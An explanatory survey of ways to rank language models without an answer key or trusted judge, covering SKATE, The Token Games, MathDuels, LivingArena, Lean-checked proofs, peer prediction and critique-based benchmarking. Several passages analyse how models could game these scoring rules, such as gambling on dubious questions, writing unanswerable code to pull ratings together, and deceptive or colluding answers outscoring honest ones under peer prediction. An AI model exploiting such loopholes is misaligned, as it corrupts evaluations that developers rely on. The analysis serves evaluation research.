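# Scoring competing AI systems without a trusted judge

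## Why AI systems are sometimes scored without an answer key or a trusted judge

Judge-free scoring is a family of methods for ranking AI systems when nobody has a list of correct answers and nobody's judgment of an answer is final. The competing systems write the test questions, look for mistakes in one another's answers or grade one another, and in some methods scores depend on statistical relationships among the answers. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language. Letting rivals test each other is a much older idea, but researchers turned to these methods in the mid-2020s, when models were becoming too capable for the tests that people could write and mark.

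### The contest of 1535

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test in which language models set each other mathematics problems, is modelled on a contest between two Italian mathematicians, Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior. In February 1535 each man left thirty problems with a Venetian notary, Iacomo Zambelli. Each then had forty or fifty days to work on the other's list, and whoever solved more would win. The loser of each problem owed a dinner, according to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, taken from Fabio Toscano's book *The Secret Formula*. University teachers' reappointment and salaries also depended on such contests, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive.

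All thirty of Fior's problems came down to one kind of equation, x³ + px = q in modern notation, as Katscher notes in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*. Fior had studied under Scipione dal Ferro, who had found a method for that kind and never published it. In a conversation translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, Tartaglia later said that Fior expected him to fail on every problem because a treatise by "Brother Luca" (Luca Pacioli) held that no general rule was possible. But Tartaglia had found the rule himself on 12 February. By his own account this was shortly before the lists changed hands, though Katscher places it shortly before the solutions were due. Tartaglia solved all thirty problems in about two hours. Fior solved none of Tartaglia's, which were each of a different kind.

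Zambelli's role was small. He held the sealed lists of problems so that neither man could change his own after seeing the other's. He did not choose the problems, vouch for their fairness, or decide whether a solution was correct. History News Network notes that the two sides customarily argued over disputed solutions in public, before judges and a crowd. Problems like Fior's left little to argue about, because someone who had no idea how to solve them could still test a proposed answer. One of them asks for a number which, added to its own cube, makes five. To test 1.516, one cubes it to get about 3.484, then adds 1.516 to get 5.000.

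Custom also forbade contestants from setting problems they could not solve themselves. Only honor enforced this rule, and another mathematician, Zuanne de Tonini da Coi, had ignored it five years earlier.

The lopsided score of thirty to nil is an awkward measure of skill because it depended on Tartaglia finding one rule. If he had missed it, the score would have been nil to nil, even though he could set thirty different kinds of problem and his opponent had only one inherited secret.

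### What an answer key and a judge require

Developers normally score a model with an answer key or a judge. An answer key is a set of reference answers, fixed before the test and treated as correct, so the grader only has to compare the model's answers with them. Somebody must know the right answers beforehand to write the key. A judge is a person or a model whose overall verdict on an answer decides its score. The judge must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one by reading it, and must be free of the biases that researchers have documented in model judges, such as a preference for longer answers.

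Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a judge depends on an answer key. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, whose answers a program could compute from 45,441 device records, and had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, mark 4,530 answers from six systems. Claude's marks agreed with the computed truth on 99.4% of the answers with the key and 84.9% without it. Only about a fifth of the answers were correct, so a grader that marked everything wrong would have reached 79.6%. Without the key, Claude rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Giving it passages from the scientific literature hardly helped.

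The judge's errors were also uneven across the competing systems. For one system that drew its answers from a database, the judge accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers and estimated accuracy at 66.4%, when it was actually 52.6%. A smaller judge, Qwen3-14B, gave first place to a system that had looked nothing up and was right 4.2% of the time. Many of these questions ask for medians or counts over a large literature, which nobody can verify by reading an answer, so scoring errors should be smaller where the judge can work out the answer itself.

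### Four conditions under which the usual method fails

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime", in which the usual process of building a dataset, writing an answer key and grading against it no longer detects real improvement in the best models. The paper gives four conditions, at least one of which must hold.

The first is that people cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough. A useful question must be too hard for current models, have a definite answer, and take a person only reasonable effort to write. These requirements now conflict. Mathematicians reportedly took months to write the few hundred research-level problems in FrontierMath. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro scored 40.7% on the benchmark's first three tiers. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated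 it* (2026) that models had reached 94% on the benchmark by September 2026.

People may also be unable to confirm the reference answers, in which case an answer proposed by a model is of little use to them. Marro and colleagues consider two remedies and find both insufficient. Tools such as algebra systems extend what a person can check, but the person still has to operate them correctly and interpret the output. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, work only for questions that have been formalized, and the formal statement may differ from what the question meant. Both objections are sound. A further objection, that a long formal proof written by an AI forces people to trust the AI, is weaker. The proof assistant checks each step whoever wrote it, so a person only has to understand the statement being proved. Confirming the answer is therefore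 much less of a problem when the question has a faithful formal statement and the answer is a formal proof.

The third condition concerns whole answers. There may be no one available who can confirm that a fifty-page proof is valid throughout, even with a reference proof. The condition matters little for short answers if the answer key is correct, which is why Claude did so well on the solar-cell questions once it had the numbers.

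Finally, people may be unable to tell whether a question is difficult or ambiguous. If every model fails a question, it may require a new idea, leave out an assumption, or be impossible to answer. Finding out which usually means solving the problem or coming close, and until someone does, the best and worst questions in a test can produce the same results.

Marro and colleagues argue that each condition is likely to hold as models improve. Models exhaust new benchmarks quickly, which is good evidence for the first condition. For the other three, they mostly offer reasoning. In their own experiment, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science could still settle most of the disputes that reached them.

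### Roles, rules and incentives

In many of these protocols, each model is both an author, which writes questions and usually supplies its own answers, and a solver, which answers questions that others wrote. Researchers also call the author a setter, questioner or benchmarker, and the solver an answerer. A critique is a claim that a question or an answer has a specific fault, submitted with evidence. An adjudicator rules only on that claim, not on the answer as a whole.

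A scoring rule assigns points to outcomes, which gives competitors an incentive to do whatever earns points. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple rule. One model writes a question, a panel of three outside models checks that the question is sound, and a second model, the solver, answers it. The writer loses a point if the panel rejects the question. If the solver answers correctly, it gains a point. If it fails, the writer gains a point, or less after repeated successes in the same subject.

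If only the author's own points count, a risky question is worth asking when it is more likely to defeat the solver than to fail the panel's check. Claude Opus 4.6 was a poor author by this measure. Only 4.4% of its questions defeated the solver and the panel rejected 30.0%, so it averaged −0.256 points per question. But Chen and colleagues award each game to the model with more total points. The author loses one point when the panel rejects a question, and the opponent gains one point when the solver answers correctly. Both outcomes change the margin by the same amount, so an author trying only to win games could gamble on dubious questions and do no worse than if it had asked easy ones.

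An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each competitor, such that no competitor can do better by changing its own strategy alone. A rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a best choice when the others report honestly, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly. This is a weaker guarantee than the name suggests, because the same rule may have other equilibria and the definition does not cover competitors who change strategy together.

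### Four substitutes for the judge

A program can compute the answers to some questions. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes a game in which models write pieces of code and ask their rivals what the code will output. Running the code gives the correct answer, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the question. But the competitors choose the questions, so people still have to trust that the questions measure something worth measuring. When Gould and colleagues kept a question only if the model that wrote it could answer it, most models did better on their own questions than on their rivals'. Predicting the output of code is also a narrow skill, and a trivial one for a model that can run the code.

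MathDuels relies only partly on a program. Software compares each solver's answer with the one given by the problem's author, which may be wrong. When the two differ, a language model called the verifier decides whether the problem is well posed and which answer is right. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-high as the verifier, and it excluded 11 of 570 problems. It was also one of the nineteen competitors and finished with the highest solver rating. When they repeated the check on 414 problems with another competitor, Gemini-3.1-Pro-high, the two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one model explains the ranking, but it doesn't rule out shared error, in which several models make the same mistake because their developers built them in similar ways.

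The second substitute is a narrow ruling on an alleged error. Marro and colleagues let an answer stand until a rival produces a witness against it, meaning a short piece of evidence, such as a counterexample, that an adjudicator can check without understanding the whole answer. The adjudicator needs less knowledge than a judge would, but must still reject false claims of error. The method depends more on the rivals, because a wrong answer passes if none of them can or will find the error. Survival is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than a correct mark from a good key. The method is of little use in subjects where errors leave no such evidence.

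Competing systems can also pool their grades. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model ranks all the answers to a question, including its own, with the names removed and the order shuffled. No single model decides the result, but enough of them must recognize a good answer, and their mistakes must not all favor the same answers. Removing the names reduces favoritism only to the extent that a model cannot recognize its own writing.

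The last substitute uses a statistical relation among the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction, which gives an answer points if it helps a separate model, the expert, predict what other competitors answered. The expert can be much weaker than the competitors and doesn't have to judge which answer is right, but it must report its probabilities faithfully. The basic guarantee also assumes that everyone involved starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. A second theorem relaxes that assumption for large and varied groups, but neither theorem covers collusion. In one test with four participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive.

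### What a rule rewards and what models do

Researchers can work out on paper what incentives a scoring rule creates, but they need experiments to learn how models behave under it. In most experiments so far, researchers only prompted the models with written instructions describing the game, and did not train them over many rounds to raise their scores. A prompted model may overlook the incentive, or do what the instructions suggest for reasons unrelated to its score.

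In the SKATE experiment, Gould and colleagues told the models one scoring rule and ranked them by another. According to the prompt, a model earned one point for writing a valid question and one for every question it answered correctly, including its own. Neither point depended on a rival getting anything wrong. The researchers then ranked the models with TrueSkill, a rating system that compares players in pairs, so a rival's failure did help. They also varied how much the models could see of earlier questions and results. The extra information barely changed the rankings, and the researchers saw no strong strategic use of it. They caution that the prompt may have failed to bring out the play they intended. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, have since been superseded.

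LivingArena, run in 2026 on newer models, gives more mixed results. The authors responded to a solver's failures, but less than the points would justify. Their next question stayed in the same subject 20.2% of the time after a failure, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. When the same author returned to a subject where the solver had failed in earlier games, the solver failed again 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% for subjects with no earlier failure. A second success in a subject earns full credit, a third earns half, and a fourth earns a fifth. At those rates, the third attempt is worth about 0.16 points, compared with 0.07 for a fresh subject, and moving on becomes the better choice only at the fourth. Yet the authors moved on immediately after about four in five failures. The protocol encouraged them to explore all six subjects and gave them strategic guidance, so their behavior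 may owe as much to the instructions as to the scoring rule.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, from the theory alone, one would expect peer prediction to work only on models trained on its reward. They extend the argument to models that reason, while answering, about how to raise their scores. In their tests, the scores also ranked larger Llama models above smaller ones without any such training. This result is informative about those models but does not test the guarantee, because models that were not pursuing the score had no reason to look for a strategy that scores higher than honesty.

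The same caution applies to loopholes. LivingArena's scoring arithmetic allows the free gamble, but the results don't show any model taking it. When Chen and colleagues read the rejected questions, they found mistakes, such as calculations that contradicted the submitted answer and code whose output depended on an unstated language version.

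## Models set problems for one another and a program checks the answers

A program replaces the judge only for the checks it performs, and these vary between contests. In SKATE, the code-prediction game, the program works out the correct answer to every question. In The Token Games, a newer contest, it tests a competitor's proposed solution. In MathDuels, it only compares two answers, and a language model judges the cases where they differ.

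### Predicting what code will print

A full game of SKATE lasts fifty rounds. In each round, every model writes one short Python program, and all the models, including the one that wrote it, try to predict what it will print. Gould and colleagues ran each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and took the output as the correct answer. One question adds up the positions of the letters in "hello" whose numerical codes are greater than 108. The code for l is exactly 108, so only o, with 111, counts. Python numbers positions from zero, so the answer is 4.

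An author has three attempts per round to produce an acceptable question. The code must run without error, and the author must supply nine different wrong answers for a multiple-choice test. The researchers also rejected questions that were too similar to the author's own earlier ones. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. This filter catches near-duplicates, such as a second program that loops over the letters of a short word, but it does not force authors to explore new kinds of problem. Gould and colleagues point out that all the models in a game could share a weakness that no author tests.

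Models' answers to multiple-choice questions depend on which options they see and in what order, so a single answer is poor evidence. Each solver sees the same question many times, each time with the correct answer and three of the nine wrong ones in a new order. Repetition stops when the standard deviation of the solver's score, √(p(1 − p)/N), falls below 0.05, where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of repetitions. A model that is right half the time needs about 100 repetitions, and one that is right 90% of the time needs about 36. Random guessing would score 0.25 on average.

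### From scores to a ranking

TrueSkill, the rating system that Gould and colleagues used, describes each player's skill with a bell curve. The middle of the curve, μ, is the best estimate of that skill, and the width, σ, shows how uncertain the estimate is. Every player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. A surprising result, such as a win over a much higher-rated player, changes μ a lot, while an expected one mostly reduces σ. In SKATE, each pair of models plays a match on a question, and the model with the higher score wins unless the scores differ by less than 0.05, which counts as a draw. Six models play fifteen matches on a question, but the results all come from the same six scores, so the matches are not independent and σ is probably too small.

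The prompt offered points for valid questions and correct answers, but the ranking used a different rule. Under the prompt, a model earned the point for an answer if it was right at least 55% of the time. A model that scored 0.60 earned as much as one that scored 1.00, although TrueSkill would record a loss for the first and a win for the second. A valid question helped its author in the ranking only if the author answered it better than at least one rival. The researchers also tried a ranking that counted only whether each model reached 55%, which matched the prompt more closely but separated the models less clearly.

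Gould and colleagues also wrote in the prompt that the way to win was to ask questions that competitors could not answer. This strategy helps a model finish ahead of its rivals, but easy questions are the safest choice for scoring as many points as possible. Hard questions in this experiment are thus weak evidence that the models were pursuing points, because the prompt explicitly requested them.

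Gould and colleagues assume that a task on which all models do equally well leaves the ratings unchanged, but TrueSkill, the ranking rule, moves two players' estimates toward each other when they draw. A weak model could therefore gain by writing code so complicated that every model has to guess. The prompt discouraged this by asking for puzzles that the author could solve at least 55% of the time, but the ranking did not penalize it.

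### Why weak authors can separate strong solvers

Claude Sonnet 4 won the six-model game with a rating of 30.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.5 (25.7), Gemini 2.0 Flash (24.7), GPT-4o (24.1), Claude Haiku 3 (21.8) and Claude Haiku 3.5 (21.7). The ranking was close to the models' ranking on MMLU-Pro, an established test of general knowledge and reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but with six models a single swap changes that figure noticeably.

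Gould and colleagues tested whether weaker models could rank stronger ones. They had the four lower-ranked models play without the two Sonnets, then gave the resulting questions to Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 ranked clearly above Sonnet 3.5, and the ranking hardly changed when the two Sonnets joined the game and wrote questions of their own.

A model can set questions it cannot answer because the sandbox supplies the answers. The model only needs to write code that runs, which is often easier than predicting what the code will do. A model acting as judge would have to know which prediction was right. Haiku 3.5 never wrote a question that it could answer reliably, yet its questions still counted in the ranking.

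The result has not been tested very far, though, because both Sonnets still made mistakes on the weaker models' questions. If a model made none, there would be nothing to measure, and stronger models might be needed to write the questions. Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 did write harder questions as the game went on, and their rivals' average scores on those questions fell.

### Puzzles that test a proposed solution

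*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses a more flexible kind of question called a programming puzzle. One model writes a function that returns either true or false, and another has to find an input that makes it return true. Running the function confirms a solution without requiring a method for finding one. Fior's problem from 1535 could be written as a function that cubes a number, adds the number itself, and tests whether the result is close enough to five.

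The author must submit a solution with the puzzle. If that solution fails when the program runs it, the solver gets a point. If it works and the solver fails, the author gets a point. If both succeed, the round is a draw. This rules out puzzles with no solution, but an author can still build a puzzle around a solution that nobody else could find.

Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels among eighteen models for about $2,400 in total. Each model wrote seven puzzles per duel. GPT-5.4 came first and won 60.4% of its rounds as an author. GPT-5.5 came second with 38.2%, and no other model reached 34%. Nearly all the leading models solved more than 85% of the valid puzzles they received, so much of the difference between them came from the puzzles they wrote.

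Setting bad puzzles can badly hurt a model's ranking. A version of GPT-5.5 that spent little computation on reasoning solved 89.3% of valid puzzles, the fifth-best rate, but finished fourteenth overall. It lost only 7.4% of its rounds as a solver, so most of the points against it must have come from failing to solve its own puzzles. In SKATE, by contrast, a model whose question was rejected missed an opportunity but received no other penalty in the ranking.

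### Comparing answers in MathDuels

Ordinary mathematics problems rarely come with a program that can compute or test the answer. In MathDuels, Xu and colleagues had each of nineteen models write thirty problems, five in each of six fields of mathematics. A model first wrote a prompt asking for a difficult problem in a given field. The researchers then gave that prompt back to the same model, which wrote a problem and an answer in the form of a single expression. Finally, the model rewrote the problem one or more times to make it harder.

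The extra stages made the problems harder. In a separate test with the four strongest authors, solvers made errors on 5.1% of problems that the models wrote directly, 9.5% of those from the first two stages, and 25.0% of those from all three. Letting the solvers run code only reduced the 25.0% to 21.1%. This is an advantage over SKATE, where a model that can run code can answer everything.

The harder problems written by strong models tended not to have an obvious method of solution. Gemini-3.1-Pro-high (the suffix means high reasoning effort) asked how many groups, a basic kind of algebraic structure, have 2,024 elements and satisfy a certain condition on some of those elements. The solver had to work out what the condition implied before any standard method would apply, and only eight models succeeded. Grok-4.20-high wrote a question in the same field that can be answered directly with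 a textbook formula, and every model solved it.

Each model attempted every problem that it had not written. Software then compared its answer with the author's, treating equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 2/4 as the same. This comparison does not check whether the author's answer is correct. Kimi-K2.5 wrote a problem about how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11, and gave the answer as 199. The correct answer is 98. On a clock face, any two chosen numbers must be at least three hours apart. There is 1 way to choose no numbers, 12 ways to choose one, 42 to choose two, 40 to choose three and 3 to choose four. Sixteen models found the right total, but the software alone would have marked all of them wrong.

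### The verifier as a judge in a limited role

If even one solver disagrees with the author's answer, the problem goes to the verifier, GPT-5.4-high, which also receives the solvers' reasoning. The verifier either excludes the problem or selects the correct answer from those submitted. The selected answer replaces the author's for scoring, as it did with Kimi-K2.5's problem. After the verifier's exclusions, 559 problems and 10,062 attempts remained.

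In these cases the verifier is a judge, because its choice of answer decides which solvers receive credit. It rules only on short final answers, only after a disagreement, and cannot propose an answer of its own. It still had to rule on 61% of the valid problems, about 340, because at least one solver got each of those wrong. If all the solvers repeat the mistake of the problem's author, there is no disagreement, so the verifier doesn't check the answer and it counts as right.

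GPT-5.4-high and the second verifier, Gemini-3.1-Pro-high, nearly always agreed on which problems to exclude, and they chose the same answer on 99.4% of the problems that both kept. The researchers worked through the two disagreements by hand and found that each verifier was wrong once. Taking each verifier's most common answer from three attempts corrected both mistakes.

LivingArena, by Chen and colleagues, relies on models even more. The panel must accept each question unanimously, and it then grades the solver's answer by majority vote. This allows questions on history or linguistics, for which no program could produce an answer, but a mistake by the panel can affect every round.

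### The Rasch and Bradley–Terry formula

A plain percentage of problems solved would be slightly unfair in MathDuels, because no model attempts its own problems. The author of the hardest problems would face an easier test than everyone else. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated the ability of each solver and the difficulty of each problem together, using the Rasch model from educational testing. If a solver has ability s and a problem has difficulty d, then

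P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d)))

A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, and each additional logit of advantage multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.718. The chance of success is therefore 73% with an advantage of one logit, 88% with an advantage of two, and 27% with a disadvantage of one.

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula for matches between two players, with the opponent's strength in place of the problem's difficulty. An attempt at a problem is in effect a match between the solver and the problem. Elo ratings, used in chess, measure strength on a different scale, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten. One logit is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Henniger and Poesia calculated Elo ratings for their models from the results of whole duels,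 counting a draw as half a win for each side. A 100-point lead on this scale means an expected win rate of 64%.

To fit the model, Xu and colleagues chose the abilities and difficulties that made the observed results most probable. A problem that every system solved would be given an infinitely low difficulty, so they added a small penalty for extreme values. The formula depends only on differences, so they had to fix one rating, and they chose to set Grok-4.1-fast-high at 1500. GPT-5.4-high scored 2268, which is 768 points or 4.4 logits higher. On a problem that Grok-4.1-fast-high has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.4-high should succeed 98.8% of the time.

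Under the Rasch model, two solvers that attempt the same problems and solve the same number get the same rating, whichever ones they solved. Xu and colleagues' claim that success on a hard problem is more informative about ability than success on an easy one is therefore a little misleading. Difficulty affects the ratings here because the solvers attempt slightly different sets of problems. The model also gives each problem a single difficulty for all solvers, so it can't represent a problem that is hard only for one rival.

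### Why the best solver did not come first

A model's author rating in MathDuels is the average difficulty of its valid problems, converted to rating points. MathDuels caps the credit when the model's own answer was wrong. The final rating is the average of the model's solver and author ratings.

| Model | Solver rating | Author rating | Final rating | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-high | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 | 1 |
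| GPT-5.4-high | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2-high | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 | 3 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6-high | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 | 4 |
| Grok-4.20-high | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 | 12 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-low | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 | 19 |

GPT-5.4-high was the best solver by 54 points, but Gemini-3.1-Pro-high was the best author by 151. Other models solved only 62.9% of Gemini's problems on average, the lowest rate for any author. Gemini ranks first under the chosen equal weighting of solving and authoring, but GPT-5.4-high would come first if solving counted for more than about 74% of the total. The order of the top two is also uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for their final ratings overlap, at 1856 to 2000 for Gemini and 1798 to 1975 for GPT-5.4-high. Many models in the middle of the table could plausibly move several places.

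Solving and authoring are related but different skills. Across all nineteen models, the rank correlation between solver and author ratings is about 0.59. Grok-4.20-high was seventh as a solver and last as an author, while Gemini-3-Flash-low was last as a solver and eighth as an author. In LivingArena, where an author also loses points for invalid questions, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76.

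The two newest models in the contest, Gemini-3.1-Pro-high and GPT-5.4-high, wrote much harder problems than the rest. About 27.6% of their problems stumped at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems by the other seventeen models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the test will keep getting harder as stronger models join, but the evidence so far comes from only these two newcomers. The paper also attributes 275 problems to the two models, though at thirty each they would have written only sixty, so the size of the difference is less certain than the percentages suggest.

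The published ranking includes models released up to March 2026, which newer ones have since superseded. Xu and colleagues add new models to their public leaderboard, so any citation of a MathDuels rating should include its date.

### Proof checkers as graders

The contests described so far score only the final answer, so a lucky guess or a right answer reached by faulty reasoning earns full credit. A proof checker (also called a proof assistant) checks the whole argument, and nobody needs to have a proof in advance. Lean is a widely used proof checker.

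Gould and colleagues suggested Lean proofs as a task for SKATE. As an example, they asked GPT-5 to prove that two natural numbers a and b are equal if they divide each other. Lean rejected the proof. The researchers, who say they are not experts in Lean, suspected that the proof needed to show that a was greater than zero. It also contains a simpler mistake. Since b divides a, there is a number l for which a = b × l, but GPT-5 used b = a × l. Lean's rejection is enough to score the attempt, so nobody has to find either fault.

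Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and grading these still takes a lot of expert time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five systems in October 2026. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days to grade the solutions. The best system answered nine problems correctly. The reviewers also assessed how well the systems explained their proofs and credited earlier work, and found adequate citations in only four of the ten solutions by GPT-6 Astra. A proof checker could have checked whether formal versions of these proofs were correct, but it can't assess explanations or citations.

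In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used Lean and two other verification systems to check repairs to real software. They took 500 reported faults and used AI to produce a formal specification, a version of the repaired code, and a proof that the code met the specification. In one case, the charting program Matplotlib cut off part of some histograms because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The repaired code uses all the points, and the Lean proof shows that it returns the correct edges for every possible list of points, whereas ordinary tests can try only some of those lists.

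Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 85.0% of the 500 faults according to the usual hidden tests. The figure fell to 58.2% when other models searched for inputs on which its repairs behaved differently from the accepted ones. Nearly a third of the repairs that had passed were therefore wrong on some input that the tests did not cover.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean proves exactly the statement it receives. The histogram specification mainly requires that every point lie inside the box the code returns and that each side of the box touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, code that always returned an enormous box could meet the specification, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it even though the chart would be useless.

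This kind of omission is common when models write the specifications. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only a fault report and the existing code, and asked it to write a specification and code that met it. A panel of three model auditors accepted 61.4% of the specifications in Lean. The most common failing, in 37.2% of cases, was that the specification left out part of the required behavior, though it was usually right about the behavior it did cover.

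The quality of the specification also affected the repairs. When Claude wrote its own specification in Lean before repairing the code, 83.8% of its repairs passed the hidden tests, slightly fewer than when it had no specification. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, 95.2% passed. Some of that gain came from learning which parts of the code to change, but most of it remained when the researchers gave Claude that information separately.

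To make their own specifications reliable, Ma and colleagues confirmed that the faulty code failed each one, introduced small errors into the repaired code to see whether it then failed too, and had models look for wrong code that would pass. They also had to write assumptions about how the unchanged parts of each program behave, which they tested on many inputs. They acknowledge that none of this can prove that a specification matches what the person who reported the fault wanted. Lean can check the proofs without a judge, but the method still uses models to judge the specifications.

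A contest could avoid having to check translations from ordinary language by treating the formal statement as the question itself. Authors would set theorems in Lean and solvers would submit proofs. Every accepted proof would deserve its point, even if the theorem was trivial or strange. The ranking would show which models are best at proving the theorems their rivals set. Someone would still have to confirm that the translations were accurate before anyone could apply the ranking to problems that people pose in words.

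## An answer stands until a rival proves an error in it

Lean can't check questions and answers written in ordinary language, because it needs a formal statement. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a protocol by Marro and colleagues, instead relies on rival models to find errors and an adjudicator to confirm them.

### What counts as proof of an error

A rival can prove an error with a counterexample, a failed test case, an incorrect algebra step or a contradiction between two passages, because an adjudicator can check each against a short excerpt of the answer.

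Suppose a question asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upward. A solver tries many values, gets a prime each time, and answers yes with two pages of argument. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41 × 41. The number 40 is the witness, and an adjudicator can confirm it by checking this arithmetic, without reading the two pages.

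Marro and colleagues write the adjudicator's task as Check(w; q, a, B), where w is the witness, q the question, a the answer and B a limit on time or effort. The result is "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". They require that the adjudicator never uphold a false witness. If this requirement is met, an upheld witness proves that the answer is wrong. Whether an answer survives depends on which critics looked, who adjudicated and how much effort they could spend, so Marro and colleagues suggest rerunning old questions as stronger critics appear.

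The protocol allows three kinds of critique. In an incorrectness claim, the critic alleges an error in the answer, as with n = 40. In an ill-posedness claim, the critic alleges a fault in the question. If the question had asked about "small n" without giving a range, the answer would depend on whether 40 counts as small, and the two readings of "small" would be the witness. In an obscurity claim, the critic alleges that the answer leaves out something needed to check it. "No, by a standard result" is a correct answer to the prime question, but it could lose to an obscurity claim because it gives the adjudicator nothing to verify.

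### From the question to the ruling

Each question's author also submits an answer. All the other models may criticize both, and a single upheld critique of any kind removes the question and every result on it. This check is meant to remove questions that are ambiguous or that the author can't answer. It doesn't remove hard questions that the author built by working backwards from a known answer.

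Each of the other models then submits an answer or declares that it has failed, in which case the author wins. The author acts as the critic of each answer. If it accepts the answer, the solver wins. If it submits a critique, the two models can exchange up to five messages each, and either can concede early. The models not involved in the dispute then vote on the critique. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, a person reads the claim, the witness and the exchange, and decides. Marro and colleagues drop the result if the person can't decide.

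Because the ruling covers only the critic's claim, a solver can win with a wrong answer. If the critic had said that the formula fails at n = 39, the adjudicator would have to reject the critique, because 39² + 39 + 41 = 1601, which is prime. Critiques of trivial matters such as inconsistent notation also fail. But a critique that makes several claims succeeds if at least one of them identifies a real error.

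In one dispute from the experiment, a solver gave the correct formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, one measure of the size of a mathematical operator, but called it the trace norm, which is a different measure. The critic pointed this out and the solver conceded. Five of the six voting models upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted to reject it, although it wrote in the same reply that the critique was valid. That one vote was enough to send the dispute to a person.

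The protocol tests the author's answer more severely than the solver's, because seven rivals can criticize the author's answer but only the author criticizes the solver's. A solver's wrong answer is therefore more likely to survive when the question's author is weak.

### The rating model

Marro and colleagues rate the models on the results that remain after removing the dropped ones. For solver b and the i-th question by author a,

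P(solver wins) = σ(β_b − α_a − δ_{a,i}), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here β is the solver's strength, α is the author's strength, and δ is how much harder the question is than the author's typical one. This is the Rasch formula from MathDuels with the question's difficulty split into α + δ. If β is 2 and α is 0.5, the solver has a 62% chance of correctly answering a question with δ = 1 and a 92% chance with δ = −1.

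The split helps because only seven rivals attempt each question, too few to estimate its difficulty reliably. The fit starts by assuming that all three quantities lie near zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for δ and estimated standard deviations of 5.8 for α and 4.5 for β. When solvers fail on many questions by the same author, the fit therefore attributes more of the difficulty to the author's strength than to the individual questions.

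Marro and colleagues also considered giving each model three scores, for writing questions, answering them and finding errors. They dropped the idea because they couldn't separate the first skill from the third using the results. When an answer survives, the question may have been too easy, which should lower the question-writing score of the model that wrote it. Or the answer may have contained an error that this model missed, which should lower its error-finding score. The recorded result is the same in both cases, so α has to cover both skills.

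Several critics could check the same answer. If one finds a real error that another missed, the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference. Marro and colleagues leave this comparison to future work. They also decided against a single overall score, because the rank correlation between author and solver strength was only 0.69. They warn that a high α has no clear meaning outside the protocol.

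### The experiment with eight models

The competitors ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, which were among the strongest models in late 2025 but have since been superseded by newer ones. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. Seven rivals attempted each question, which gave 2,464 question-answer pairs. Each model had up to five attempts to get a question through the gate, and 271 of the 352 questions passed. The four strongest models succeeded every time, while GPT-3.5 succeeded for only 8 of its 44 questions.

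Solvers gave an answer in 1,819 of the remaining 1,897 pairs. The authors accepted 1,201 of these answers and criticized the other 618. The final totals imply that 593 of the critiques, or 96%, succeeded. Only 44 disputes about answers went to people. People ruled on 186 claims in total, including disputes about questions and preliminary experiments. This took them about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim if that figure covers all of them.

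The solver ratings had rank correlations of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82 with the models' scores on three mathematics contests, AIME, BRUMO and HMMT. The four strong models scored above 81% on every contest and the four weak ones below 28%. Even a ranking that put the strong group above the weak group and ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment shows that the protocol can distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-4o, but it offers little evidence that the protocol can rank the leading models, which is the protocol's main purpose.

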